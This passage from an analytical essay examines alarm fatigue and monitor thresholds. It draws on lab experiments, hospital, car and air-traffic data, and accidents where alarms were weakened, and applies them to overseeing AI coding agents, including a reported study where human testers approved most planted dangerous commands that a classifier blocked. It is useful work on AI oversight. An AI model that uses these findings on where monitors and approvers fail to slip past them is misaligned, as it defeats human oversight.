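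Other experiments complicate that conclusion. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2013) tested again whether reliance and compliance are independent, and Manzey and colleagues count the result among those in which false alarms affected both. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that alerts prone to misses hurt performance, and that performance improved with alerts set to give four false alarms for every miss.

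The comparison by Dixon and colleagues also has limits. Each group had only eight students, and failures were as common as normal trials. The alarm with many misses sounded so rarely that students could monitor the gauge themselves, and they did so nearly as well as students with no alarm. After every trial, the screen flashed red or green to show students whether they had been right. People who rely on an AI monitor rarely get that feedback after a miss, so misses may reduce their reliance much less than in this experiment.

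If false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance, raising a monitor's threshold will probably make people more willing to leave an agent alone, even though the monitor will miss more real problems.

### Missing rare targets

People can miss rare threats even when no machine raises false alarms. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

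Wolfe and others later attributed most of this rare-target effect to people raising their threshold, so that they needed more evidence before reporting a target. Under the rule in the previous section, raising the threshold is correct when threats become rarer and the harm from each kind of error doesn't change. It becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than the searcher's incentives reflect.

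Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in a similar search that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer, so some misses were hasty key presses rather than failures to see the tool. An approval prompt usually doesn't let the user correct a mistake, because the agent runs the command as soon as the user approves it.

The effect applies to anyone who reviews many alarms or permission requests, since they are looking for the rare dangerous one. Even a reviewer who never decides to ignore the monitor may start to look less carefully.

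### Anthropic's study of approval prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that applied this kind of test to a coding agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ever ran.

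Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person who checked every command alongside the classifier would have raised the number stopped by only six, to 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they tended to miss the same commands the classifier missed. With the classifier in place, people would see far fewer prompts and might read each one more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

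The testers also got worse over a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts blocked about 5%. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, and it fits the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which differences between the groups grew in the second half of the test.

But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned the number of earlier prompts at random. If it didn't, quick and careless testers could have reached more prompts before the dangerous one. Suppose half of the testers were careful and blocked 29% of dangerous commands, and the other half were hasty and blocked 5%. The average block rate early in a session would be 17%. If only hasty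 testers got past 50 prompts, the rate after that point would be 5%, even though nobody had become less careful.

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, or may already have had a habit of approving commands at work. Others may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual, so it is hard to say whether programmers at work would do better or worse than 13.6%.

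To test directly whether harmless prompts cause the problem, researchers could assign some testers to see five of them before the dangerous command and others to see fifty. If the tasks were otherwise the same, a difference between the groups would be evidence of fatigue. The study shows convincingly that these testers were a weak check, but it gives only suggestive evidence that the earlier prompts were the reason.

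The comparison with the classifier also leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier test suggests that the classifier is much more selective than that, since its complete check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, but that test used different actions. The study also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. If they refused 13.6% of those too, they weren't recognising danger at all, but if they refused almost none, they recognised some danger and needed strong evidence before they stopped a command.

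Anthropic published these results in the post that announced auto mode as the default for many customers, so it had a commercial reason to show that people do poorly and the classifier does well. The post doesn't explain how the company chose the dangerous commands, and a different selection could change both scores. A modest bias wouldn't close the wide gap between people and the classifier. But the classifier's 89% score applies to clearly dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier test, it caught 83% of the real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

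### When people set the threshold

In all of these studies, the experimenters controlled the alarm, and participants could only answer it or ignore it. Ignoring an alarm is a decision that a person can reverse when the next one sounds. After someone raises the threshold, some of those later alarms never sound, and everyone who relies on the monitor loses the chance to respond to them.

In two experiments reported in *The Triad of Risk-Related Behaviors (TriRB)* (Ben-Asher and Meyer, 2018), people played a game like Tetris while occasional attacks threatened their earnings. The cost of protection, the reliability of the alerts and the severity of the attacks had different effects on how much risk players exposed themselves to, how they used security features and how they responded to alerts. These results are a reason not to assume that people who ignore many alarms will switch off the protection,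 or that people who answer every alarm are content with how many they get.

A few experiments have let participants choose the threshold. In one of the first, by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998), people who adjusted it themselves did almost as well as people whose system adjusted it optimally, though about 30% of the adjustments people made were in the wrong direction.

*Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) examined a situation closer to AI monitoring. In a simulated computer security task, some participants had a warning system with a fixed low threshold, and others could choose the threshold themselves. Those who could choose preferred high thresholds. They also trusted the system more, responded to its alarms more often and performed better than the fixed-threshold group.

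This is direct evidence that people choose a less sensitive monitor when they can. It also supports the previous section's calculation that a higher threshold can be better if people respond to the remaining alarms. However, participants who were more willing to take financial risks chose higher thresholds. In a company, how much a monitor catches could therefore depend on the temperament of whoever can change its settings. Wiczorek and Zirk recommend adjustable thresholds for less safety-related uses, and they count computer security among these.

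Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, doubt that users can often find the right alert threshold. They argue, from analysis rather than a new experiment, that users overreact to false alarms and struggle to collect the information they need. In an earlier laboratory study, *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) removed the need to collect this information by telling participants the base rate and the exact penalty for each error.

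The participants, 72 engineering students in the first experiment and 57 in the second, inspected simulated factory products. A red or green light was their only information about each product, and they could move the light's threshold after every ten products. In the first experiment, either 15% or 85% of products were faulty. Students lost 120 points for one kind of error and 50 for the other, and they learned the result of every decision. One group also saw the precision of each possible threshold and the share of green lights that would be correct. Another group saw recall and the false positive rate, and a third saw none of these figures.

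Students usually moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. The group that saw precision responded well to changes in the base rate and had the best average score, but it almost ignored the cost of each error. The table gives that group's average thresholds when 15% of products were faulty. The thresholds are likelihood ratios, as in the previous section, so a higher number means fewer alarms.

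| | Best threshold | Average chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Miss costs 120, false alarm costs 50 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Miss costs 50, false alarm costs 120 | 13.6 | 6.8 |

The students set the threshold too low when false alarms were penalized more heavily, so they weren't simply trying to avoid alarms. When misses were penalized more heavily, they set it too high, even though they personally lost the points and saw every mistake. An operator whose misses hurt other people and mostly stay hidden has less reason to set the threshold correctly.

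Many students in the second experiment said they chose thresholds by aiming for about 95% on one of the two percentages they saw and about 85% on the other. That worked fairly well when faults were common. Botzer and colleagues predicted that if fewer than one product in a thousand were faulty, people who insisted on precision above 80% would choose extremely high thresholds and detect very few faults, but they left this for later experiments to test. In the earlier example, where ten actions in a million are harmful, the monitor would need a threshold of about 5.6 to reach 80% precision, and it would then catch about one harmful action in 200.

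## Field observation in hospitals, cars and control towers

Hospitals, cars and air traffic control centres have used alarms for decades, and researchers have counted how often those alarms sound and how often people switch them off. These studies observe people doing real work, often with lives at stake. But the researchers don't randomly assign people to good or bad alarms, so the counts show what people do better than they show why people do it or what they miss as a result.

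### Alarms in intensive care

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) counted every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages on a screen, and the other 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

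Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 of the audible alarms, all of them from six types that warn of abnormal heart rhythms. The nurses looked at seven electrical views of the heart, along with blood pressure and oxygen signals, and found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. Patients' movements often caused the false alarms. For example, brushing their teeth can produce a signal that looks like a lethal rhythm.

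One patient with an unusually weak signal produced 45% of the alarms that the nurses judged. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too, so the patient doesn't explain the high share of false alarms. But the six alarm types made up only 3% of audible alarms, and nobody judged the rest.

Many of the correct alarms were also of little use. The alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping, sounds after six fast beats in a row. The nurses confirmed 168 real episodes, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died. So about one in 290 of these alarms signalled such an emergency, and the nurse who heard it had to tell it apart from the others.

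Drew and colleagues found that nurses in such units often left the hospital's default settings alone instead of widening the alarm limits, even when the defaults made no sense for the patient. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. The monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days. If all of those were audible, as the default settings specified, this patient produced about 8% of the audible alarms in the five units that month. A nurse could have stopped most of them by raising the limit to 150 and turning the irregular-heartbeat alarm into a text message.

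Nurses also neglected a setting that would have made the monitor more accurate. The monitor can misclassify a paced heartbeat as a dangerous rhythm unless its pacemaker mode is on, but staff had activated that mode for only a third of patients with pacemakers. False alarms therefore don't always lead people to change a monitor's settings, even when the change would be harmless or an improvement. Busy people may put up with the noise and may then stop listening to it. Drew and colleagues recorded alarms and settings, not how nurses responded, so their data can't show how often that happened.

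### Deaths linked to alarms

The best-known figures on harm come from *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013). The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals and keeps a database of serious incidents. According to ECRI (2013), a non-profit that studies patient safety, the Commission received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these events, 80 ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and 5 in extra care or a longer stay.

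The Joint Commission also cited more than 560 deaths in a US Food and Drug Administration database. The Commission's announcement gives the period as four years, but Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Safety* dates the deaths from January 2005 to June 2010, which is five and a half years.

These totals are probably too low, because hospitals underreport such events. The totals also mix different failures. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* lists devices that sound alike, default settings that nobody changed and alarms that nobody answered. Staff who hear too many alarms may also turn them down or off, according to the alert. A death counts as alarm-related whether a nurse switched off the alarm or failed to hear it, so the totals can't show how many patients died because someone had weakened a monitor.

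These observations also don't show how much of the problem false alarms cause. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, people generally accept that more alarms lead to more alarm fatigue, but evidence of how strong the link is is lacking, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure fatigue. A hospital with many alarms may also have sicker patients and busier nurses, either of which could lead to missed alarms.

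### Making hospital alarms quieter on purpose

After the count in San Francisco, the hospital turned two kinds of audible alarm into silent text messages. One was for runs of three to five premature heartbeats. The other was for accelerated ventricular rhythm, an abnormal but fairly slow rhythm that needs no treatment in hospital under published guidelines. The second had sounded 4,361 times in the month. The nurses judged 95% of those alarms false, and none coincided with a cardiac arrest.

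The hospital detuned this alarm openly. It first measured what the alarm was catching, and Drew and colleagues published the change and the reasons for it. The evidence that the change is safe is limited, because only 99 patients had triggered the alarm. Even with no arrests among 99 patients, the true risk could be as high as about 3%, so the case for the change depends more on the guidelines than on the month's data.

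The manufacturer had set this alarm to appear only as text, and the hospital had made it audible, so the new setting restored the factory default. The change would count as detuning when compared with the previous month's settings, but not when compared with the factory settings. The hospital had also lowered the upper heart-rate limit from the factory's 150 to 130, which is why the patient with the irregular heartbeat caused so many alarms.

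The change to the slow-rhythm alarm removed only about 1% of audible alarms. Better detectors could have removed many more false alarms without losing real ones. In 91% of false alarms for a stopped heart, the nurses could see a heartbeat in at least one of the seven electrical views. Drew and colleagues concluded that software using all seven views could have avoided many of these alarms.

Delays could produce larger reductions. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate by Welch that lengthening the delay on blood-oxygen alarms from 5 to 15 seconds could cut them by 70%. However, Welch used recorded data and did not study what happened to patients. The San Francisco recordings also show that a delay can be too long. A 10-second delay on the alarm for ventricular tachycardia would eliminate 85% of the 168 real alarms, and all 12 emergencies would still trigger one. A 30-second delay would eliminate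 even more alarms, but each of the 12 emergencies would have lasted half a minute before anyone was alerted. Drew and colleagues called that rule "too extreme".

Recorded data can show which alarms a new setting would remove, but it takes a trial to find out whether nurses would respond better to the ones that remain. In 2014, Drew and colleagues were completing a trial that randomly assigned patients. It tested a 20-second delay on blood-oxygen alarms combined with a lower alarm limit of 88% oxygen saturation instead of 90%, and was designed to measure harm to patients as well as the number of alarms. Because it changed both settings at once, it could test whether the combination was safe but not how much each change contributed.

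A trial also has to be large to rule out harm. In the month of the count, 17 of the 461 patients, or 3.7%, had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. If a hospital with the same rate gave half of its patients the quieter settings, it would need about 1,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of arrests by the usual statistical standard. The five units would treat that many in less than three months. To have the same chance of detecting a 25% increase, the hospital would need about 14,600 patients, which would take the five units more than two and a half years. A trial that finds no increase in arrests over a few months therefore rules out a very large rise in deaths or injuries, but not a moderate one.

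### Warnings that drivers switch off

In 1988, the psychologist Robert Sorkin published a short note called *Why are people turning off our alarms?*, which Acoustics Today still cited in 2019. In cars, researchers can at least count how many people turn warnings off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, sends observers to dealerships to check which warnings are on when customers bring their cars in for service. The count therefore doesn't depend on drivers remembering or explaining their settings.

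*Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 check of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers. Systems that keep a car in its lane were on in 51% of the vehicles, and systems that prevent front collisions were on in 93%. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports a repeat of the check in 2023, which covered 2,384 vehicles from six manufacturers and also included speeding warnings.

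| System | On in 2016 | On in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Front crash prevention | 93% | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 51% | 87% |
| Speed warning, visual | not checked | 70% |
| Speed warning, audible | not checked | 14% |

Annoyance is a main reason drivers turn warnings off, and in normal driving they get lane warnings much more often than collision warnings. Many drivers change lanes without signalling, so the system warns them about something they did on purpose. The warning is correct, since the car did cross the line, but the driver has no use for it. Early systems also beeped, which made a harmless lane change sound urgent. Drivers in surveys found collision warnings more useful.

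Drivers may also lose less by switching off lane warnings than by switching off automatic braking. Cox and colleagues cite studies in which automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by up to half, while lane warnings cut the crashes they are meant to prevent by only 3% to 11%. But IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* suggests that the benefit was small partly because many drivers had switched the warnings off. If half of drivers had done so, and they were otherwise like the rest, an 11% reduction across all equipped cars would mean a 22% reduction in cars with the warnings on. A monitor that people often switch off can therefore look less useful than it is, which gives them another reason to switch it off.

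The rise from 51% to 87% probably overstates the change. Mazda and Volvo supplied about 60% of the cars in 2023 and had the highest rates, 99% and 93%. If each of the six manufacturers counted equally, the average would be 77%. That is still a large improvement, and the rate also rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo, which took part in both studies.

More drivers kept their lane systems on partly because the systems became less annoying and more useful. Nearly all the cars in 2023 could steer or brake gently to stay in the lane, compared with 44% in 2016, and most manufacturers had replaced the beep with a vibration in the steering wheel. In an earlier field test, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. Manufacturers increased use without making the systems less sensitive, but these comparisons between different cars can't separate the effect of each change.

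Manufacturers had also made the system harder to switch off in about half of the cars, where the driver had to go through a settings menu instead of pressing a button. These systems were 15% more likely to be on, after adjustment for manufacturer and other differences. A little inconvenience may stop people from switching off a monitor in a moment of irritation.

But the observers could record only the stored setting. Some Mazdas have a button that turns off several warnings until the next start. A driver who pressed it on every trip would still appear in the data as someone who keeps the warnings on. Cox and colleagues also excluded systems that switch back on with every start, so the braking figure for 2023 comes from only 293 vehicles. By then, participating manufacturers had mostly removed the option to turn automatic braking off permanently.

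A warning that was off had also not necessarily been switched off by the driver. Audible speed warnings were on in 2% of Mazdas that had them, but in 16 of the 19 Hyundais and Kias. The owner's manual for one Mazda model indicates that speed warnings are off by default. If other Mazdas are the same, most of their owners never disabled the warning and may not know it exists. The low overall figure of 14% therefore reflects manufacturers' choices as well as drivers' dislike of the sound.

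Speed warnings also show what thresholds people choose outside the laboratory. Most drivers could choose how far above the speed limit to go before the car warned them. About 28% of those who had turned on the sound chose 10 miles per hour or more, compared with about 7% of those who used only the visual warning. This fits Wiczorek and Zirk's finding that people prefer high thresholds when they can choose, and suggests that they do so more often when the alarm is intrusive. This evidence is only tentative, because just 94 drivers used the sound and only Volvo offered the highest settings. Some drivers who set a high threshold might otherwise turn the alarm off completely.

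### Air traffic controllers who did not cry wolf

Air traffic control provides the best evidence against the idea that false alarms always make people ignore real ones. Controllers receive a conflict alert when two aircraft appear likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five US facilities (*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, 2009). They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond and whether the aircraft came too close.

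Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts didn't ignore more of the true ones or respond to them later, and aircraft at those facilities didn't come too close to each other more often. Controllers had often responded before the alert went off.

One reason may be that about 53% of the alerts were true. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people still responded promptly when only 39% were true. The result is therefore consistent with the laboratory findings, but it is weak evidence about monitors whose alarms are nearly all false. A comparison of five facilities could also miss a modest effect, particularly if the facilities with more false alerts had more experienced controllers or lighter traffic.

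Controllers also watch the traffic continuously, so they don't depend on the alert to find out what is happening and can judge it against what they already know. The students in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues could similarly judge alerts by checking the underlying data. In *ATC Signaling Systems*, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) attribute the result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the task. That explanation is plausible but untested, and Rice had worked on the original study. The explanation would apply much less to a programmer who leaves an agent running and returns to find an approval prompt for a command they have never seen.

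In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots. In 67% of the cases where controllers responded to an aircraft involved in an alert, they did so before the alert. When the alert came first, they typically waited more than a minute before giving the pilot advice or an instruction. Many probably waited to see how the situation developed, so a slow response didn't necessarily mean that the controller had ignored the alert.

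Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that between 81% and 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, far more than the 47% that Wickens and colleagues counted as false. The difference is mostly because Allendoerfer and colleagues counted alerts as nuisances if controllers didn't respond or had already responded before the alert. At en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, controllers gave no response to 62% of alerts, and about two-thirds of their responses to the other 38% came before the alert. Adding two-thirds of 38% to 62% gives about 87%, and the same calculation for facilities near airports gives about 81%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, a later paper by Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), put the unnecessary share at 62% for en-route centres and 44% for facilities near airports, counting only the alerts that received no response.

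An alert about something the controller already knows may be a nuisance, but it also shows that the detector works. If an organisation counted such alerts as errors and raised the threshold to remove them, it would also lose alerts for conflicts the controller had overlooked. A narrow exception would be safer for some of these alerts. About half of the aircraft involved in en-route conflict alerts were on flights such as military exercises, whose movements controllers had often agreed in advance. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended a suppression function that works like a snooze button, so the alert returns if the situation meets further criteria.

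None of the 2,053 conflict and low-altitude alerts in their wider sample led to an officially recorded error. But even if one alert in 2,000 led to an error, a sample of this size would contain no errors about 36% of the time. The US National Transportation Safety Board had investigated 11 accidents in which controllers missed an alert or didn't act on it properly. Both findings can be true, because a failure rare enough to be absent from a few thousand alerts can still cause accidents across a whole country.

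Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts that a system in West African upper airspace issued between January and November 2023. Only two were real. In 82% of cases, the system had combined position data incorrectly and treated one aircraft as two, or had found a conflict where there was no aircraft at all.

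About 0.6% of this system's alerts were correct, which is close to the precision of the example monitor in the earlier section after the operator raised its threshold. In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they analysed each false alert before acknowledging it. The other seven, or 27%, said they suppressed the alerts because there were so many. Even at this precision, most controllers said they still checked, perhaps because the system raised only about one alert a day. An AI monitor with the same precision could raise hundreds a day, and checking each one would take most of the working day.

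Diack and colleagues found no record of an incident, and controllers had other, more reliable alerts for conflicts. But two real alerts in 11 months are too few to show that suppressing alerts was safe. If each real alert had gone to one of the 26 controllers at random, there would have been a 53% chance that both reached a controller who checks alerts.

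## Accidents in which a nuisance alarm had been weakened

The West African controllers who suppressed false alerts had no recorded accident, so their experience is little evidence of the harm the habit could do. Accident investigators start from the harm and work backwards, with access to recordings, software and witnesses. Four well-known accidents involved an alarm that people had weakened or begun to ignore because it went off too often. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for causes and does not assign legal blame, investigated three of them. The account of the fourth relies on sworn testimony.

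### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Of the four cases, this one most resembles AI monitoring, because software had to classify what it detected and decide whether to interrupt what the car was doing.

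NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes two limits on the car's automatic braking. The software could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second every second, roughly three-quarters of what the brakes could achieve on that road. It also had to build up the braking gradually. If avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking than these limits allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and held back braking for one second.

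During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. The car gave the operator no alert when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because the software might make the car swerve or brake violently for hazards that did not exist. If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

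The car's records show what happened in the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | The classification returns to "vehicle" |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
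| 2.6 | 44.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software places a bicycle fully in the car's path; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends and the alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Poor detection used up far more time than the delay did. After first detecting the woman, the car took 4.4 seconds to treat her as an emergency. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The delay then took up one second of the remaining 1.2.

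Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. The car could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so it still would not have braked hard. The operator would have heard the alert a second earlier, at about the time she looked up anyway.

The delay mattered much more in combination with the other settings. According to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, if the car had braked as hard as its limits allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 under the original limit on how fast braking could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at 20 to 25 mph. If Uber had loosened that limit but kept the delay, the car would still have hit her at close to 39 mph, because it would have had only 0.2 seconds to brake.

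The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, not because of false alarms. The radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British research group, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

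With the factory braking off and its own braking restricted, Uber depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017. After a new tablet made it easier to log events, it cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

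The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The board accepted that briefly holding back braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since a system under development makes errors. It objected that Uber had removed several layers of protection without adequately managing the remaining risk. The delay, the disabled factory braking and the missing second operator each had a separate justification, much as each department at Zeebrugge had made choices that suited its own work.

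Uber had chosen the delay deliberately, so people at the company knew about it. But Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and past driving gave little warning. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the city's ten-year crash history listed no injured pedestrians on that stretch of road. Fortune (2018) reported that, days before the crash, a manager emailed executives with concerns about the unit's safety culture, writing that "cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage". In most of the incidents that Uber later disclosed to the NTSB, another vehicle had hit the test car.

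Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later. By then it had shortened the delay in stages, testing the effect each time, and then removed it. The new software could brake to soften an impact, kept its record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object, and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car.

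According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that these changes had not led to more hard braking for false hazards. That suggests a better detector could prevent much of the needless braking that the delay was meant to prevent. But the new tests were run on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe, so they do not show how often the car would have braked needlessly on the old routes.

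### Korean Air flight 801

On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 coming in to land on Guam at night hit a hill about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a ground system on the island that used radar to detect aircraft flying too low and alert air traffic controllers, who could then warn the pilots.

When the FAA installed the system in 1990, it covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. It raised many warnings that controllers considered false, so FAA staff prepared new software that suppressed all warnings within 54 nautical miles. This left coverage only in a ring one nautical mile wide, less than 4% of the original area, and the approach to the airport was deep inside the suppressed zone. The change took effect in February 1995.

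According to NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), FAA staff at the Guam facility, the regional office and the technical center reportedly agreed to suppress the warnings until they found a better solution. An FAA order called for a brief written report whenever staff suppressed such warnings. However, nobody documented the agreement, and the FAA could not give investigators the specific reasons for it.

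The FAA then missed several chances to restore the system, according to NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000). In July 1995, inspectors noted the suppression but listed it as "informational", so nobody had to follow it up. A new digital terrain map was already on order, but its delivery had slipped from April to August. When the FAA installed new software in April 1996, it kept the suppressed zone. A second inspection in April 1997 did not mention the problem.

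Investigators and FAA staff later simulated the flight with the original settings and found that the system would have shown and sounded a warning about 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the radar controller to call the tower, the tower to warn the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill.

The suppressed warning might not have prevented the crash. The radar controller had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it over to the tower. A second radar system, which the FAA had not suppressed, displayed a visual warning six seconds before the crash, and the controller did not act on it. The suppressed system would also have sounded an alarm, which is harder to miss. But the crew did not respond in time to the cockpit's own warning system. When it warned that the plane was descending too fast, the first officer replied "sink rate okay".

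The NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause, saying that the captain had not properly prepared or flown the approach and the other two had not effectively checked what he was doing. It listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system, and the agency's failure to manage the system, as contributing factors. The FAA's summary, *Boeing 747-300*, adds that the agency had inhibited the system "due to reliability concerns".

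The FAA restored the warnings 17 days after the crash, once it had adjusted the settings to reduce false ones. About 18 nuisance alarms a day remained. At that rate, the system would have raised roughly 16,000 nuisance alarms between February 1995 and the crash. If each had taken a controller one minute, the total would have been about 270 hours, which would have been well worth spending for a good chance of saving 228 people. But controllers might have come to ignore an alarm that was nearly always wrong, which would have made that chance much smaller. Even so, the quick repair in 1997 suggests that the FAA could have found a better solution in 1995 than suppressing the warnings across almost the whole area.

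### The collision near Fort Totten

NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) covers an accident on June 22, 2009, in which one Washington Metro train ran into the back of another near Fort Totten station. According to an NTSB summary, nine people on the moving train died, including its operator, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital.

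Metro kept its trains apart using track circuits, which detect electrically whether a train is on a section of track. Its automatic control system sent each train a speed that would leave a safe distance to the one ahead. The NTSB explained in a later letter that a circuit had failed to detect the front train, so the system did not send the train behind it the commands needed to maintain that distance.

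Faulty track circuits also set off alarms, so often that staff disregarded them. This weakened the alarm without anyone raising a threshold or switching anything off, so an audit of the settings would have found it working as intended. Such an audit would also miss a programmer who approves every prompt without reading it.

The board mainly blamed the faulty circuit and the failure to use a test that would have identified it before the collision. According to jrood, in *NTSB cites track circuit failure and WMATA’s lack of safety culture*, Metro had developed the test after an incident near Rosslyn station in 2005 but had not made sure that staff used it across the network. The board also blamed the lack of a safety culture at Metro.

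That makes the case weaker evidence about alarms than the crash on Guam. Staff who took every alarm seriously would still have needed a way to tell the dangerous fault from the others. The test could do this without anyone having to stay alert through a long run of harmless alarms.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that its general alarm had been "inhibited". According to WBUR's *Worker* (2010), the system still monitored the rig for fire and for explosive and toxic gas, but its sirens and lights were off. Claims Journal (2010) reported that Williams testified managers had done this to keep false alarms from waking the crew at night.

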